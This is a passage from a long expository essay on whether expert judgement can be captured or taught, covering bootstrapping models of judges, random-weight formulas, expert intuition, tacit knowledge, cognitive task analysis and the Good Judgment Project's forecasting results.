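The equation holds because regression splits each rating, and each outcome, into a weighted sum of the cues and a residual that is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the same cues. Ratings can therefore correlate with outcomes only because the sums correlate, which gives the term with G, or because the residuals correlate, which gives the term with C. The square roots measure the size of the residuals. The model of the judge has no residual, so its accuracy is G · R<sub>e</sub>.

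Suppose the foundation had funded all two hundred proposals and later scored the results, and suppose R<sub>e</sub> is 0.6, R<sub>s</sub> is 0.8 and G is 0.9. The model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The grant-maker's weighted sum contributes 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.432, to her own accuracy, and her residuals contribute C × 0.8 × 0.6. If C is 0.05, the residuals add only 0.024, so her accuracy is about 0.46 and the foundation would do better to use the model. If C is 0.30, they add 0.144, so her accuracy is about 0.58, which is higher than the model's. She and the model are equally accurate when C is 0.225.

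When C is 0.05, what the formula leaves out is nearly all noise, so leaving it out improves accuracy. When C is 0.30, her residuals also contain valid knowledge, such as a rule that a bad idea is enough to reject a proposal whoever is on the team, or a fact in the file that the reviewers did not score. The formula removes this knowledge along with the noise. Nobody can tell which case applies from her ratings alone, because C depends on the outcomes.

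The model also keeps any faults in the judge's weights, because both her accuracy and the model's depend on G. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes a 1917 study in which Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn to predict the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely. But the model correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear.

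### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

Goldberg tested bootstrapping on data from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had asked 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience to rate 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The clinicians saw only each patient's 11 scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire. Goldberg compared their ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses of psychosis or neurosis. Meehl had chosen the task because clinicians believed they had to read such profiles as patterns, so human judgement should have suited it better than adding up the scores.

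Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. On average, the clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and their models' ratings 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than their clinicians, though never by more than 0.07. He also built the models from some of the patients and tested them on the others. When he used half the patients, 86% of the models still did better than their clinicians, and when he used a tenth, 72% did.

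His averages for the terms in the equation were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for R<sub>e</sub>, 0.77 for R<sub>s</sub> and 0.08 for C. C would have had to be about 0.13 for the clinicians to match their models. In one of the seven samples, with 181 patients, C was 0.19. The clinicians' accuracy in that sample averaged 0.20, compared with 0.13 for their models, and about half of it came from something in their reading of the scores that a weighted sum could not express. Averaged over all seven samples, this contribution was too small to offset the noise in the clinicians' judgements.

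Averaging the clinicians' ratings removed noise more effectively than modelling the clinicians did. The average of all 29 ratings of each patient correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a model of those averaged ratings correlated only 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled much of the noise, so the formula had little left to remove, but it still discarded the valid information in the residuals. The drawback of averaging, as Goldberg notes, is that every clinician has to judge every patient.

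### Random weights

The obvious explanation for bootstrapping is that an expert has sound principles and applies them unevenly, and that the model extracts the principles. Dawes gave this explanation himself in 1971. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, quotes it and adds, "I was wrong." He had asked a research assistant to try weights drawn at random. The assistant first scaled every cue so that more of it pointed to a higher outcome, then drew the size of each weight by chance. He made 10,000 such formulas for each set of data. Dawes's later paper also gives results for equal weights:

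| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (students in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades (students in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students (admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
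| Value of ellipses (trained subjects) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The figures are correlations with the true outcome, averaged over judges or formulas where there were several. Random weights did better on average than the judges' own weights in three of the five rows, and equal weights did better than the models of the judges in every row. So in the four studies of people, any weights with the right signs, applied consistently, would have produced most or all of the gain over the judge.

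This works because predictions change little when the weights change. If idea and team scores are unrelated and equally spread out, ratings that weight them one to three correlate 0.89 with ratings that weight them equally, and the correlation is higher if good ideas tend to come from good teams. On this evidence, the colleague might predict results at least as well by adding up the reviewers' two scores as by using the grant-maker's weights. He would still need someone to tell him that ideas and teams are the things to score, and that more of each is better, because Dawes randomized only the size of the weights.

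The ellipse task is a partial exception, because the judges' weights did better than random ones. Those judges had valued 180 ellipses a day for 11 days and learned the right answer after each one. This is only one laboratory task, but it fits the idea that a judge's weights are worth copying when she has had plenty of feedback. Dawes also wrote in 1972 that he was not yet willing to give up the idea that a model distils an expert's expertise.

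### How large the gain is

Reviews that pool many studies find that models of judges are typically more accurate than the judges themselves, by a correlation of less than 0.1. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers 259 sets of results from 78 papers written over five decades. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and that of their models 0.64. The models' figure is an estimate, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated it as G · R<sub>e</sub> instead of testing the models on new cases, which they say is the only real test.

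The advantage was smaller when judges had more expertise, when they could learn during the study, and when they had to work out the cues for themselves. The averages for C fit this pattern, at 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Putting Karelaia and Hogarth's other averages into the equation gives about 0.48 for an expert and 0.50 for the expert's model, compared with 0.54 for a novice and 0.67 for the novice's model. The novices score higher than the experts partly because their tasks were more predictable. Averages are a rough way to use the equation, but they suggest that a formula loses more when it copies an expert than when it copies a novice.

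*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) kept closer to real decisions and left out studies in which judges received feedback. Across 52 tasks from 35 studies, the models were better than the judges by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, with a 95% confidence interval for experts from −0.07 to 0.10, so there may be no gain over experts at all. Kaufmann and Wittmann then corrected for artefacts such as measurement error, which can hide part of a real difference. The estimated gain rose to 0.23, but they warn against comparing this directly with the 0.07 because they could correct only 31 of the studies. After correction, the gain was larger over experts (0.22) than over novices (0.17), so it is unsettled whether the models improve less on experts.

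Some results differ clearly from the average. When ten clinicians estimated people's IQs from their responses to inkblots, they did better than their models by about 0.15. Five students also beat their models, by 0.19, so expertise can't be the reason. In forecasts of temperature and rainfall, judges and models were equally accurate. Armstrong counts eight comparisons in favour of the models, two ties and one loss. The loss was very small (0.216 for the models and 0.230 for the judges) and came from a comparison with 116 interviewers who rated conscripts to the Israeli army. The interviewers favoured independent recruits, but the researchers measured success by how well recruits stayed out of disciplinary trouble, so Armstrong thinks the models did worse because they applied a wrong rule more consistently.

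Some apparent exceptions depend on how the researcher prepares the cues. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their models about 72%, and 77% of the officers did better than their own model. Goldberg noticed that a few firms had extreme ratios, so he rescaled the figures and fitted the models again. This time, 72% of the models did better than their officers. It therefore makes sense to try rescaling the cues before concluding that a judge knows something no formula could express.

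### The broken leg

The best-known objection to relying on formulas, which also comes from Meehl, is that a rare fact can settle a case, and a formula built from ordinary cases does not account for it. Armstrong illustrates this with a racehorse. A model built from past races may predict a horse's chances well, but if the horse has just broken its leg and no cue records this, the model will still rate it highly, even though anyone looking at the horse could see the problem.

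Bootstrapping studies cannot settle this objection, because most of them gave the judge only the cues that went into the formula. Goldberg's clinicians never met a patient, so they could not have seen a broken leg. Better evidence comes from wider comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction, where most formulas are built from outcomes or general knowledge rather than copied from a judge. Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 such studies. The oldest, from 1928, used a count of how many of 21 factors were in a prisoner's favour to predict which of 3,000 prisoners would succeed on parole. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

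In 1996 Grove and Meehl drew on 136 studies, the same ones behind the averages of Grove, Zald and colleagues. They counted a difference as real if it was about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinician did better in 8. The formula never used information that the clinicians lacked, and in most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula used. In a 1943 study, for instance, college counsellors had an interview with each student, a personality inventory and an eight-page form. A formula using only an aptitude score and school grades predicted women's college grades as well as the counsellors did, and predicted men's better.

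If decisive facts were common and clinicians recognised them reliably, this extra information should have put them ahead far more often. The 8 studies in their favour had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the extra information. Either broken legs are rare, or clinicians also see them where there are none, and these false alarms cancel the benefit of spotting the real ones. This is a good answer for routine predictions but a weaker one for decisions in which one missed exception does great harm, because a hit rate gives the same weight to a disastrous error as to a trivial one.

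Armstrong suggests using the formula until something important changes that it does not cover, and then overriding or rebuilding it. He adds that no researcher has found this problem to be serious. But someone still has to judge informally when an exception has arisen, and overriding the formula helps only if that person is right more often than the formula in the cases they pick. People may see too many exceptions. Dawes describes a hospital that dropped a formula for diagnosing psychosis on the grounds that it made obvious errors, although he and Goldberg knew of no clinician who had done better than the formula.

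### What passes from the judge to the formula

A formula that copies experts' judgements can save a lot of their time. Armstrong describes a hospital where 12 physicians read the files of 200 applicants for internships and then met for two full days. The reading and meetings took about 64 working days in all. He estimates that, once a model of their judgements existed, a clerk could enter the data in less than a day. The clerk would not need to understand medicine, but someone would first have to turn each file into numbers.

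According to Dawes, expertise lies mostly in choosing and coding information, because people are much better at that than at combining it. His clearest example is a study by Hillel Einhorn, in which pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They scored a number of features on each slide and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients lived, but the feature scores did predict survival when Einhorn fitted a formula to the actual survival times. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the difference between the pathologists and models of their overall ratings at −0.01, so copying those ratings with a formula did not improve prediction. The pathologists' useful knowledge was in scoring the slides, which a formula could not do for them.

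The foundation's reviewers have the same role as the pathologists. Using their scores for ideas and teams, the colleague's formula can imitate the grant-maker's ratings, and perhaps improve on them somewhat, as long as proposals resemble the two hundred he fitted it to. If the grant-maker retired, he could keep using the formula, but he would not have learned how to tell a strong team from a weak one. The formula also would not help him notice that a third quality had begun to matter. If the foundation started funding prizes, where no team exists yet when the money is committed, he would have to decide for himself what to score.

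## How experts learn, and what is lost when they explain

When the grant-maker started her job, she was probably no better than her colleague's formula at telling a strong team from a weak one. Whatever she has learned since came from reading proposals, meeting applicants and hearing how some of the grants turned out. A trainee could spend as many years learning it the same way, or she could try to explain it to him.

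### Recognising a situation

Research on how experts differ from beginners began with chess. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe how Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. Masters considered fewer moves than novices did, but good ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon later let players look briefly at a board and then recall it. Masters remembered it better than weaker players if the position could have come from a real game, but no better if the pieces were placed at random. They had learned what chess positions look like and which moves suit them, rather than improving their memory in general.

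The psychologist Gary Klein found something similar among officers who command fire crews. He and his colleagues expected a commander under time pressure to compare two options, but most commanders thought of only one. Klein calls their method recognition-primed decision-making. Suppose a commander arrives at a house with smoke coming from the ground floor:

1. He recognises the fire as a kind he has met before, in the way that one recognises a face.
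2. A plan comes to mind along with the recognition, such as sending a crew through the front door with a hose.
3. He imagines carrying out the plan, and pictures the crew crossing a floor that the fire may have weakened from below.
4. He changes the plan to avoid this, perhaps by using the side door. If he can't fix it easily, he drops it and imagines the next most plausible plan.
5. He acts on the first plan that he expects to work.

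The commander can describe the third and fourth steps because he imagines the plan deliberately. He is much less able to say why the fire looked familiar or why that plan occurred to him. So if a recruit asks for his reasons, the commander will probably talk about the floor and the side door. The recruit could have worried about the floor on his own, but he could not have come up with the plan.

### When experience teaches

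If intuition is recognition, it can only be as good as the patterns a person has stored. Klein had spent his career on experts who get things right, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his on intuitions that go wrong. They expected to disagree when they began to work together, but Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agree on two conditions that people need in order to develop skilled intuition:

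- The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that are reliably related to what happens next.
- The person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

A burning building very likely gives some sign before it collapses, and a commander who has attended many fires has had the chance to learn it. A share trader has no such signs to learn, because the share price already reflects any public information that would predict its movements. Poker players can learn which bets are better than others, even though good players still lose many hands. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so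 he spread the disease and his predictions usually came true.

James Shanteau had already reviewed the evidence on which occupations develop real expertise. Kahneman and Klein report his lists:

| Performance of experienced people | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
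| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau includes both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions in his explanation, and adds that experts do better when the thing they judge stays the same. Soil and grain stay the same, whereas most people in the second row have to predict human behaviour. Kahneman and Klein think nearly every profession belongs in the third row. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills but bad at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A financial analyst may know which firms will sell more next year without knowing which shares are underpriced.

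The first condition is hard to apply without circular reasoning. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is close to impossible partly because experts have done so badly at it. If the only evidence that an environment is irregular is that experts fail in it, irregularity can't explain why they fail. One independent check is how well the best formula predicts the same outcomes from the same cues, which R<sub>e</sub> measures in the lens model equation. But a low R<sub>e</sub> could also mean that nobody has yet recorded the right cues.

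People cannot tell whether either condition is met from how sure they feel. When Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt that he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt that he could. He and Klein argue that a skilled intuition and a lucky guess feel the same. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is, so several weak reports that agree can make someone very sure. Larrick and Feiler note that when people are 90% confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Klein thinks that people in some professions do know their limits. Structural engineers, for example, tend to refuse questions outside their field, perhaps because their mistakes are obvious and have direct consequences.

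The grant-maker's work barely meets the second condition. A research grant may take years to produce anything, and she never learns what the proposals she rejected would have achieved. Even if strong teams show reliable signs of their strength, she may have had little chance to learn what those signs are.

### Why explanations leave so much out

A learner driver starts with instructions such as "check your blind spot before changing lanes", and has to repeat them to herself as she drives. After thousands of hours, she checks without thinking about it and, as Ericsson and Simon would expect, has fewer steps to report. Larrick and Feiler add that she gets further from the beginner's point of view, so her teaching may get worse as her driving improves.

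Even an expert who can name her cues may not be able to say how they combine. The same sign can mean different things in different cases. Some signs of infection in newborns are the opposite of the signs in adults. An expert also knows what to ignore. In an experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of the features visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. The lists were accurate, but only some of the features mattered to the diagnosis. Residents did better when they read the list first, presumably because it drew their attention to features they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list. They could already pick out the important features, and a complete list interfered with that.

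Researchers have measured how much surgeons omit when they teach. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts* (2014), three experts taught an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared transcripts of the lessons with a list of 46 items drawn up with the help of three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 71% of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the five decisions. They explained how to perform an action, and not just what to do, only 13% of the time. Three surgeons who taught colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, did about as badly. The best of them described half of the steps for how to do it and 43% of the decisions.

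These samples are very small, and the transcripts record only speech, so the count misses anything a teacher shows silently, such as how to hold the scalpel. This limitation matters less for decisions, because a student who watches a surgeon change course sees the change but not what prompted it. The lists also depend on whom the researchers ask. When three surgeons described how to remove an appendix by keyhole surgery, the researchers collected 27 decision points from their combined descriptions. Individually, the surgeons named 78%, 59% and 48% of them, and only five appeared in all three descriptions.

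### Programs built from experts' rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists in effect ran a large practical test of whether experts can state what they know. They built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms and this test result, suspect this organism". A knowledge engineer interviewed the specialist, wrote down rules and ran the program on some cases. The specialist then reviewed its mistakes and suggested what was missing, and the two repeated this process many times.

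Extracting rules from specialists turned out to be slower and harder than programming the computer to apply them. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Larrick and Feiler note that experts describe their own strategies unreliably, so engineers need several techniques to capture what they do.

Some of the systems still worked well. MYCIN, a Stanford program, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists judged treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who had prescribed them. They found 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, compared with 62.5% for the best of five Stanford faculty members. Another program, XCON, checked customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers and worked out how the parts should fit together. The company relied on it for years. Both programs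 had narrow tasks and received their information in words and numbers. Someone had to examine the patient and enter the findings into MYCIN, much as pathologists had to score the slides before Einhorn's formula could use the scores.

Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky tested the bottleneck more directly in 1980, using soybean diseases. They wrote one set of rules from interviews with a plant pathologist, and had a program derive another from several hundred plants with known diagnoses. On new plants, the interview rules put the right disease first about 72% of the time, and the program's rules about 98%. The study covered only one crop, and the pathologist's knowledge was essential to both sets, because the program started from features he had helped choose. He evidently knew what to look for much better than he could explain how the features added up to a diagnosis. Dawes concluded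 the same about experts in general.

### Lasers and greased thread

Experts can fail to pass on what they know even in scientific papers, which are supposed to describe a method well enough for others to repeat it. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists in British laboratories who were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None of them had built a working one using only published papers and other written sources. Those who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one, and contact with a go-between who had not built one did not help. Neither party could tell whether the knowledge had been passed on until the laser worked.

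Collins did not assign laboratories to contact or no contact at random, so well-connected laboratories may also have been better in other ways. Some of the missing information was also perfectly easy to state, but rival laboratories kept it to themselves. Collins later took account of this by distinguishing three kinds of tacit knowledge:

- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but have not, because it is secret, or because they don't realise that the other person lacks it.
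- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, like the balance of Polanyi's cyclist.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person picks it up by living in it. An example is knowing how closely one may cut in front of another driver in a particular city.

Collins's 2001 study of sapphire shows how these get mixed up in practice. For years Western laboratories could not reproduce Soviet measurements of a property of sapphire crystals. An essay on tacit knowledge on the blog Nintil quotes Collins's account of what was missing. The experimenters hung the crystal from a fine thread, which needed a trace of grease, and a Russian scientist, Checkhov, sometimes greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. A group in Glasgow, whose notebook recorded a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease", copied the ear method and found that it worked only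 for people with the right kind of skin.

The advice to "grease the thread" was relational knowledge, because anyone could have written it in a paper. But the quality of Fred's grease was a fact about his body that he could not have taught. Collins proposed that scientists report how hard a measurement had been. A paper might say that the first success took 17 months and about 165 attempts, and that a new sample now takes about seven. This would not tell a reader how to make the measurement, but it would stop her from giving up after the tenth failure or concluding that the original result was wrong.

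Personal contact is sometimes not enough either. Nintil also describes Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons, which American engineers tried to make again decades after production had stopped. They had the original instructions and could talk to people who had worked on the project, but the work still took years and cost millions of dollars. The original process had depended on an impurity that nobody on the first team knew about, so none of them could have explained it.

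### A minute of instruction

Chick sexing is a favourite example of a skill that its practitioners cannot explain. Egg producers want to separate the sexes on the first day, before they waste feed on males. The visible difference is a bump the size of a pinhead inside the bird's vent. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers often say they have no idea how they decide, and simply see that a chick is male or female. The psychologist Irving Biederman studied a published set of 18 pictures on and off for almost two decades and could not find the difference.

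For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". When Biederman and Shiffrar sketched the shapes, Carlson agreed that they were the right shapes to look for.

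They then tested the rule on 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chicks. Everyone judged the 18 pictures, knowing that half were male. Half of the participants then spent about a minute reading a sheet that said where to look and showed drawings of the shapes, and everyone judged the pictures again in a different order. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% for people who read the sheet and fell from 59% to 54% for those who didn't. Five professionals, who had worked as sexers for 24 years on average, got 72%. The correlation between the pictures that novices found hard and those that professionals found hard also rose, from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 after it.

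The novices had not become chick sexers. The pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types, which made the professionals look worse than they are. Biederman and Shiffrar calculate that if each type had appeared as often as it does in real flocks, the professionals would have scored 84% and the instructed novices 90%. Professionals sex nearly a thousand live birds an hour and are right more than 98% of the time. With a live bird, they can press on the bump to make its shape clearer, and they have learned to open the vent without harming the chick. The uninstructed group came from a different university than the instructed group, though the two groups' scores on the first test were almost the same.

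Even so, the result suggests that a skill can take years to learn and still be explainable. The sexers said that they had needed only about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and had spent the following years mostly on rare types. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sexing live birds and having an expert check them, so each had to discover what they could have read on a sheet of paper on the first morning. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that an album of the rare types would have shortened the later learning as well.

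Nintil complains that people who discuss cases like sapphire and Fogbank are so impressed by the difficulty that "hard is made to seem impossible", and nobody proposes a solution. The cases of the chick sexers and the greased thread support this complaint. It applies best to what Collins calls relational knowledge, which someone could have explained but didn't. Nintil accepts that explanations alone cannot teach expertise, and suggests giving learners large libraries of examples with context instead. For example, a cook who can't say exactly when a steak is done can still let people watch her cook twenty of them. Nintil presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

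How closely other skills resemble chick sexing depends on their cues. Most of the sexers' judgements depend on one contrast in one place, so a single sentence can teach much of the skill. A judge who combines a dozen weak signs can't explain the skill so briefly. But nobody knew that chick sexing was easy to explain until two psychologists asked an expert to draw some circles, so we shouldn't give much weight to an expert's claim that her own skill is harder to explain.

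### Drawing the knowledge out

The usual method for drawing out an expert's knowledge is cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews, often combined with observation. The interviewer goes through the task step by step instead of asking how the expert decides in general. At each point she asks what the expert noticed, what else he could have done and what a beginner would get wrong. One version, the critical decision method, starts from a particular incident the expert remembers. This fits Ericsson and Simon's finding that people report specific episodes better than general policies.

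Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used it with nurses in intensive care for newborns, some of whom could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not say how. When asked about specific babies, they described a range of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. Researchers then confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to build a training programme. Kahneman and Klein say that the programme has spread widely, but they cite no trial of whether nurses who complete it catch infections earlier.

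Prompting helps experts describe more of what they do, but not all of it. The experts who taught the airway procedure described 44% of the items on the list when interviewers let them talk freely, and 66% when interviewers used cognitive task analysis. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, guidance from European and American surgical societies, recommends this analysis for working out what to assess, but expects it to take three to six months and typically more than 15 experts.

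The best controlled evidence that the results are worth teaching also comes from surgery. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) covers 12 studies with 327 participants. In four randomised trials, trainees taught with cognitive task analysis scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on knowledge of the procedure than those with conventional training. In another set of four, they scored 2.06 standard deviations higher on technique. If scores followed a bell curve, this second difference would put the average trainee from the new courses above about 98% of those trained conventionally.

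Effects this large warrant some suspicion. The four trials of technique had 88 participants in total, and their results varied considerably. A fifth, with medical students, found no benefit. Edwards and colleagues had some concern about bias in the studies overall, and only one study reported outcomes directly related to patient care. The new courses may also have been better organised than the old ones, in which case part of the gain came from good teaching rather than from what the interviews uncovered. Still, the courses seem unlikely to have done so well if surgeons could not put any of the important parts of their judgement into words.

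Scenario practice passes on experts' judgements without asking the experts to explain them fully. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, wrote scenarios that stopped at decision points and asked trainees to rank several options and give their reasons. A panel of experts had already done the same. Trainees then compared their rankings and reasons with the panel's and looked for what the experts had noticed that they had missed. Klein and Borders (2016) report in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* that 14 new fire officers who saw the experts' answers during practice scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts on a final scenario, while 15 who practised without seeing the answers scored 73.6. Hintze did not check whether the groups were equally good at the start.

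Klein and Borders tested the method on 59 Marines, who practised dealing with civilians without making them hostile. Three hours of training on paper, with no instructor, raised agreement with the experts by 28% compared with a control group. According to the *Case Studies* page of ShadowBox, the company that offers the training, the control group worked through the same material without the experts' feedback, so practice alone cannot explain the difference. Klein and Borders both work for companies with an interest in the method.

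A learner can also improve by practising on cases that are hard enough to get wrong. In a randomised trial, *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation*, one group practised reading CT scans on difficult cases and was taught to treat errors as something to learn from. This group later scored 60.6% on unfamiliar kinds of case. Learners given the same training with easy cases scored 45.2%, and those taught to avoid errors scored 40.9%.

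The scan readers' answers were right or wrong, and chick sexers could settle a disagreement by cutting the bird open. The fire officers and Marines, however, earned points for agreeing with a panel, which is a serious weakness if the panel is mistaken. The experts who judged ears of corn in 1917 agreed with one another too, and a trainee who learned to agree with them would have learned to overrate long ears. The foundation could easily set up scenario practice by having trainees rate old proposals and then read the grant-maker's ratings and reasons. They would probably come to rate proposals much as she does, but they would pick up her mistakes along with her skill, and nobody at the foundation could yet tell the two apart.

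## Whether good forecasting can be taught or reproduced

Skill and mistakes are easier to tell apart in forecasting. A forecaster may say there is a 70% chance that two governments will sign a treaty by June, and be no better at explaining that number than the grant-maker is at explaining her ratings. But in June everyone finds out whether the governments signed, and after a few hundred such questions, someone who knows nothing about her reasoning can tell how good she is. Researchers can therefore test whether a course or a team improves informal judgement even if no one can explain that judgement.

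Researchers usually measure forecasters' accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over forecasts. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7. A forecaster who always says 0.7 scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Another forecaster says 0.6 on some days and 0.8 on others. Her expected score is 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22 when she says 0.6, and 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22 when she says 0.8.

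If an event has a 0.7 probability, a forecaster who wavers between 0.6 and 0.8 has an expected Brier score only 0.01 worse than one who always says 0.7. Luck changes her score on a single question by much more. It would take about 340 independent questions like this one for the steady forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error. Tests of forecasting skill therefore need many questions, many people or both.

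### What an hour of training changed

The largest test was a forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone that year. The organisers chose questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that the project's combined forecasts beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. These percentages appear to be reductions in the Brier score.

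The project combined its volunteers' forecasts and then pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. If several people have different evidence and each says 70%, their evidence together often justifies more than 70%.

To test whether forecasting can be taught, the project gave randomly chosen volunteers a training module that took about an hour to read. It covered base rates, averaging several estimates, statistical models and common biases. A separate module in the first year taught people to think through scenarios. The organisers later merged the two modules and revised the combined version after watching what their best forecasters did.

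Kokotajlo reports that training improved accuracy in all four years. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues analysed the same four years and estimated that training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Trained forecasters also made more predictions per question, so some of the improvement may have come from effort, but the training seems to have had a direct effect too.

A 10% improvement is a lot for an hour's reading, but it doesn't turn an ordinary forecaster into an excellent one. The tournament used an older version of the Brier score that counts the errors on both "yes" and "no", which doubles the figures for yes-or-no questions. On that scale, random guessing in the second year would have scored 0.53, a typical forecaster scored about 0.32, and the best individual scored 0.14. Improving by 10% takes the typical forecaster to about 0.29, roughly a sixth of the way to the best.

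Working in teams helped more. Teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, and Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, calls this the strongest randomised evidence it knows of on the question in *Not So Fast* (2026). But a team can do better without any member becoming a better forecaster. For example, one person might find a fact and another spot a mistake, and the benefit may vanish when they work alone again.

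### The top two per cent

Each year the project also picked the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together the next year. These teams did 15 to 30% better than the project's prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. The markets did about 20% better than ordinary teams.

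| What the project did | How people got into the group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an hour of training | At random | 6 to 11% better than untrained forecasters |
| Put people in teams | At random | 23% better than individuals, on average |
| Put the top 2% in teams together | By their scores the year before | 15 to 30% better than prediction markets |

Superforecasters either already had their skill or acquired it by practising in the tournament. The project selected them and gave them good colleagues, but did not teach them the skill. About 70% of them stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, whereas luck alone would have kept about 2% there. The 70% figure probably overstates how stable the skill is, because superforecasters worked in better conditions than the forecasters they were ranked against. But across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated 0.65 with accuracy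 in the next, so most of the difference between people wasn't luck.

Psychologists also tried to predict accuracy from what they knew about each forecaster. Good forecasters tended to be more intelligent, to know more about politics and to be more open-minded. They also spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more. A model that combined such measures with training and teamwork had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy. The previous year's scores alone had almost the same correlation, so an organisation that scores its forecasters can identify the good ones without knowing what makes them good.

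Tetlock says the best predictor of becoming a superforecaster is commitment to self-improvement, which he says is about three times as strong a predictor as intelligence. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim, and for a definition that would let someone measure the trait, but found neither.

### Bias, information and noise

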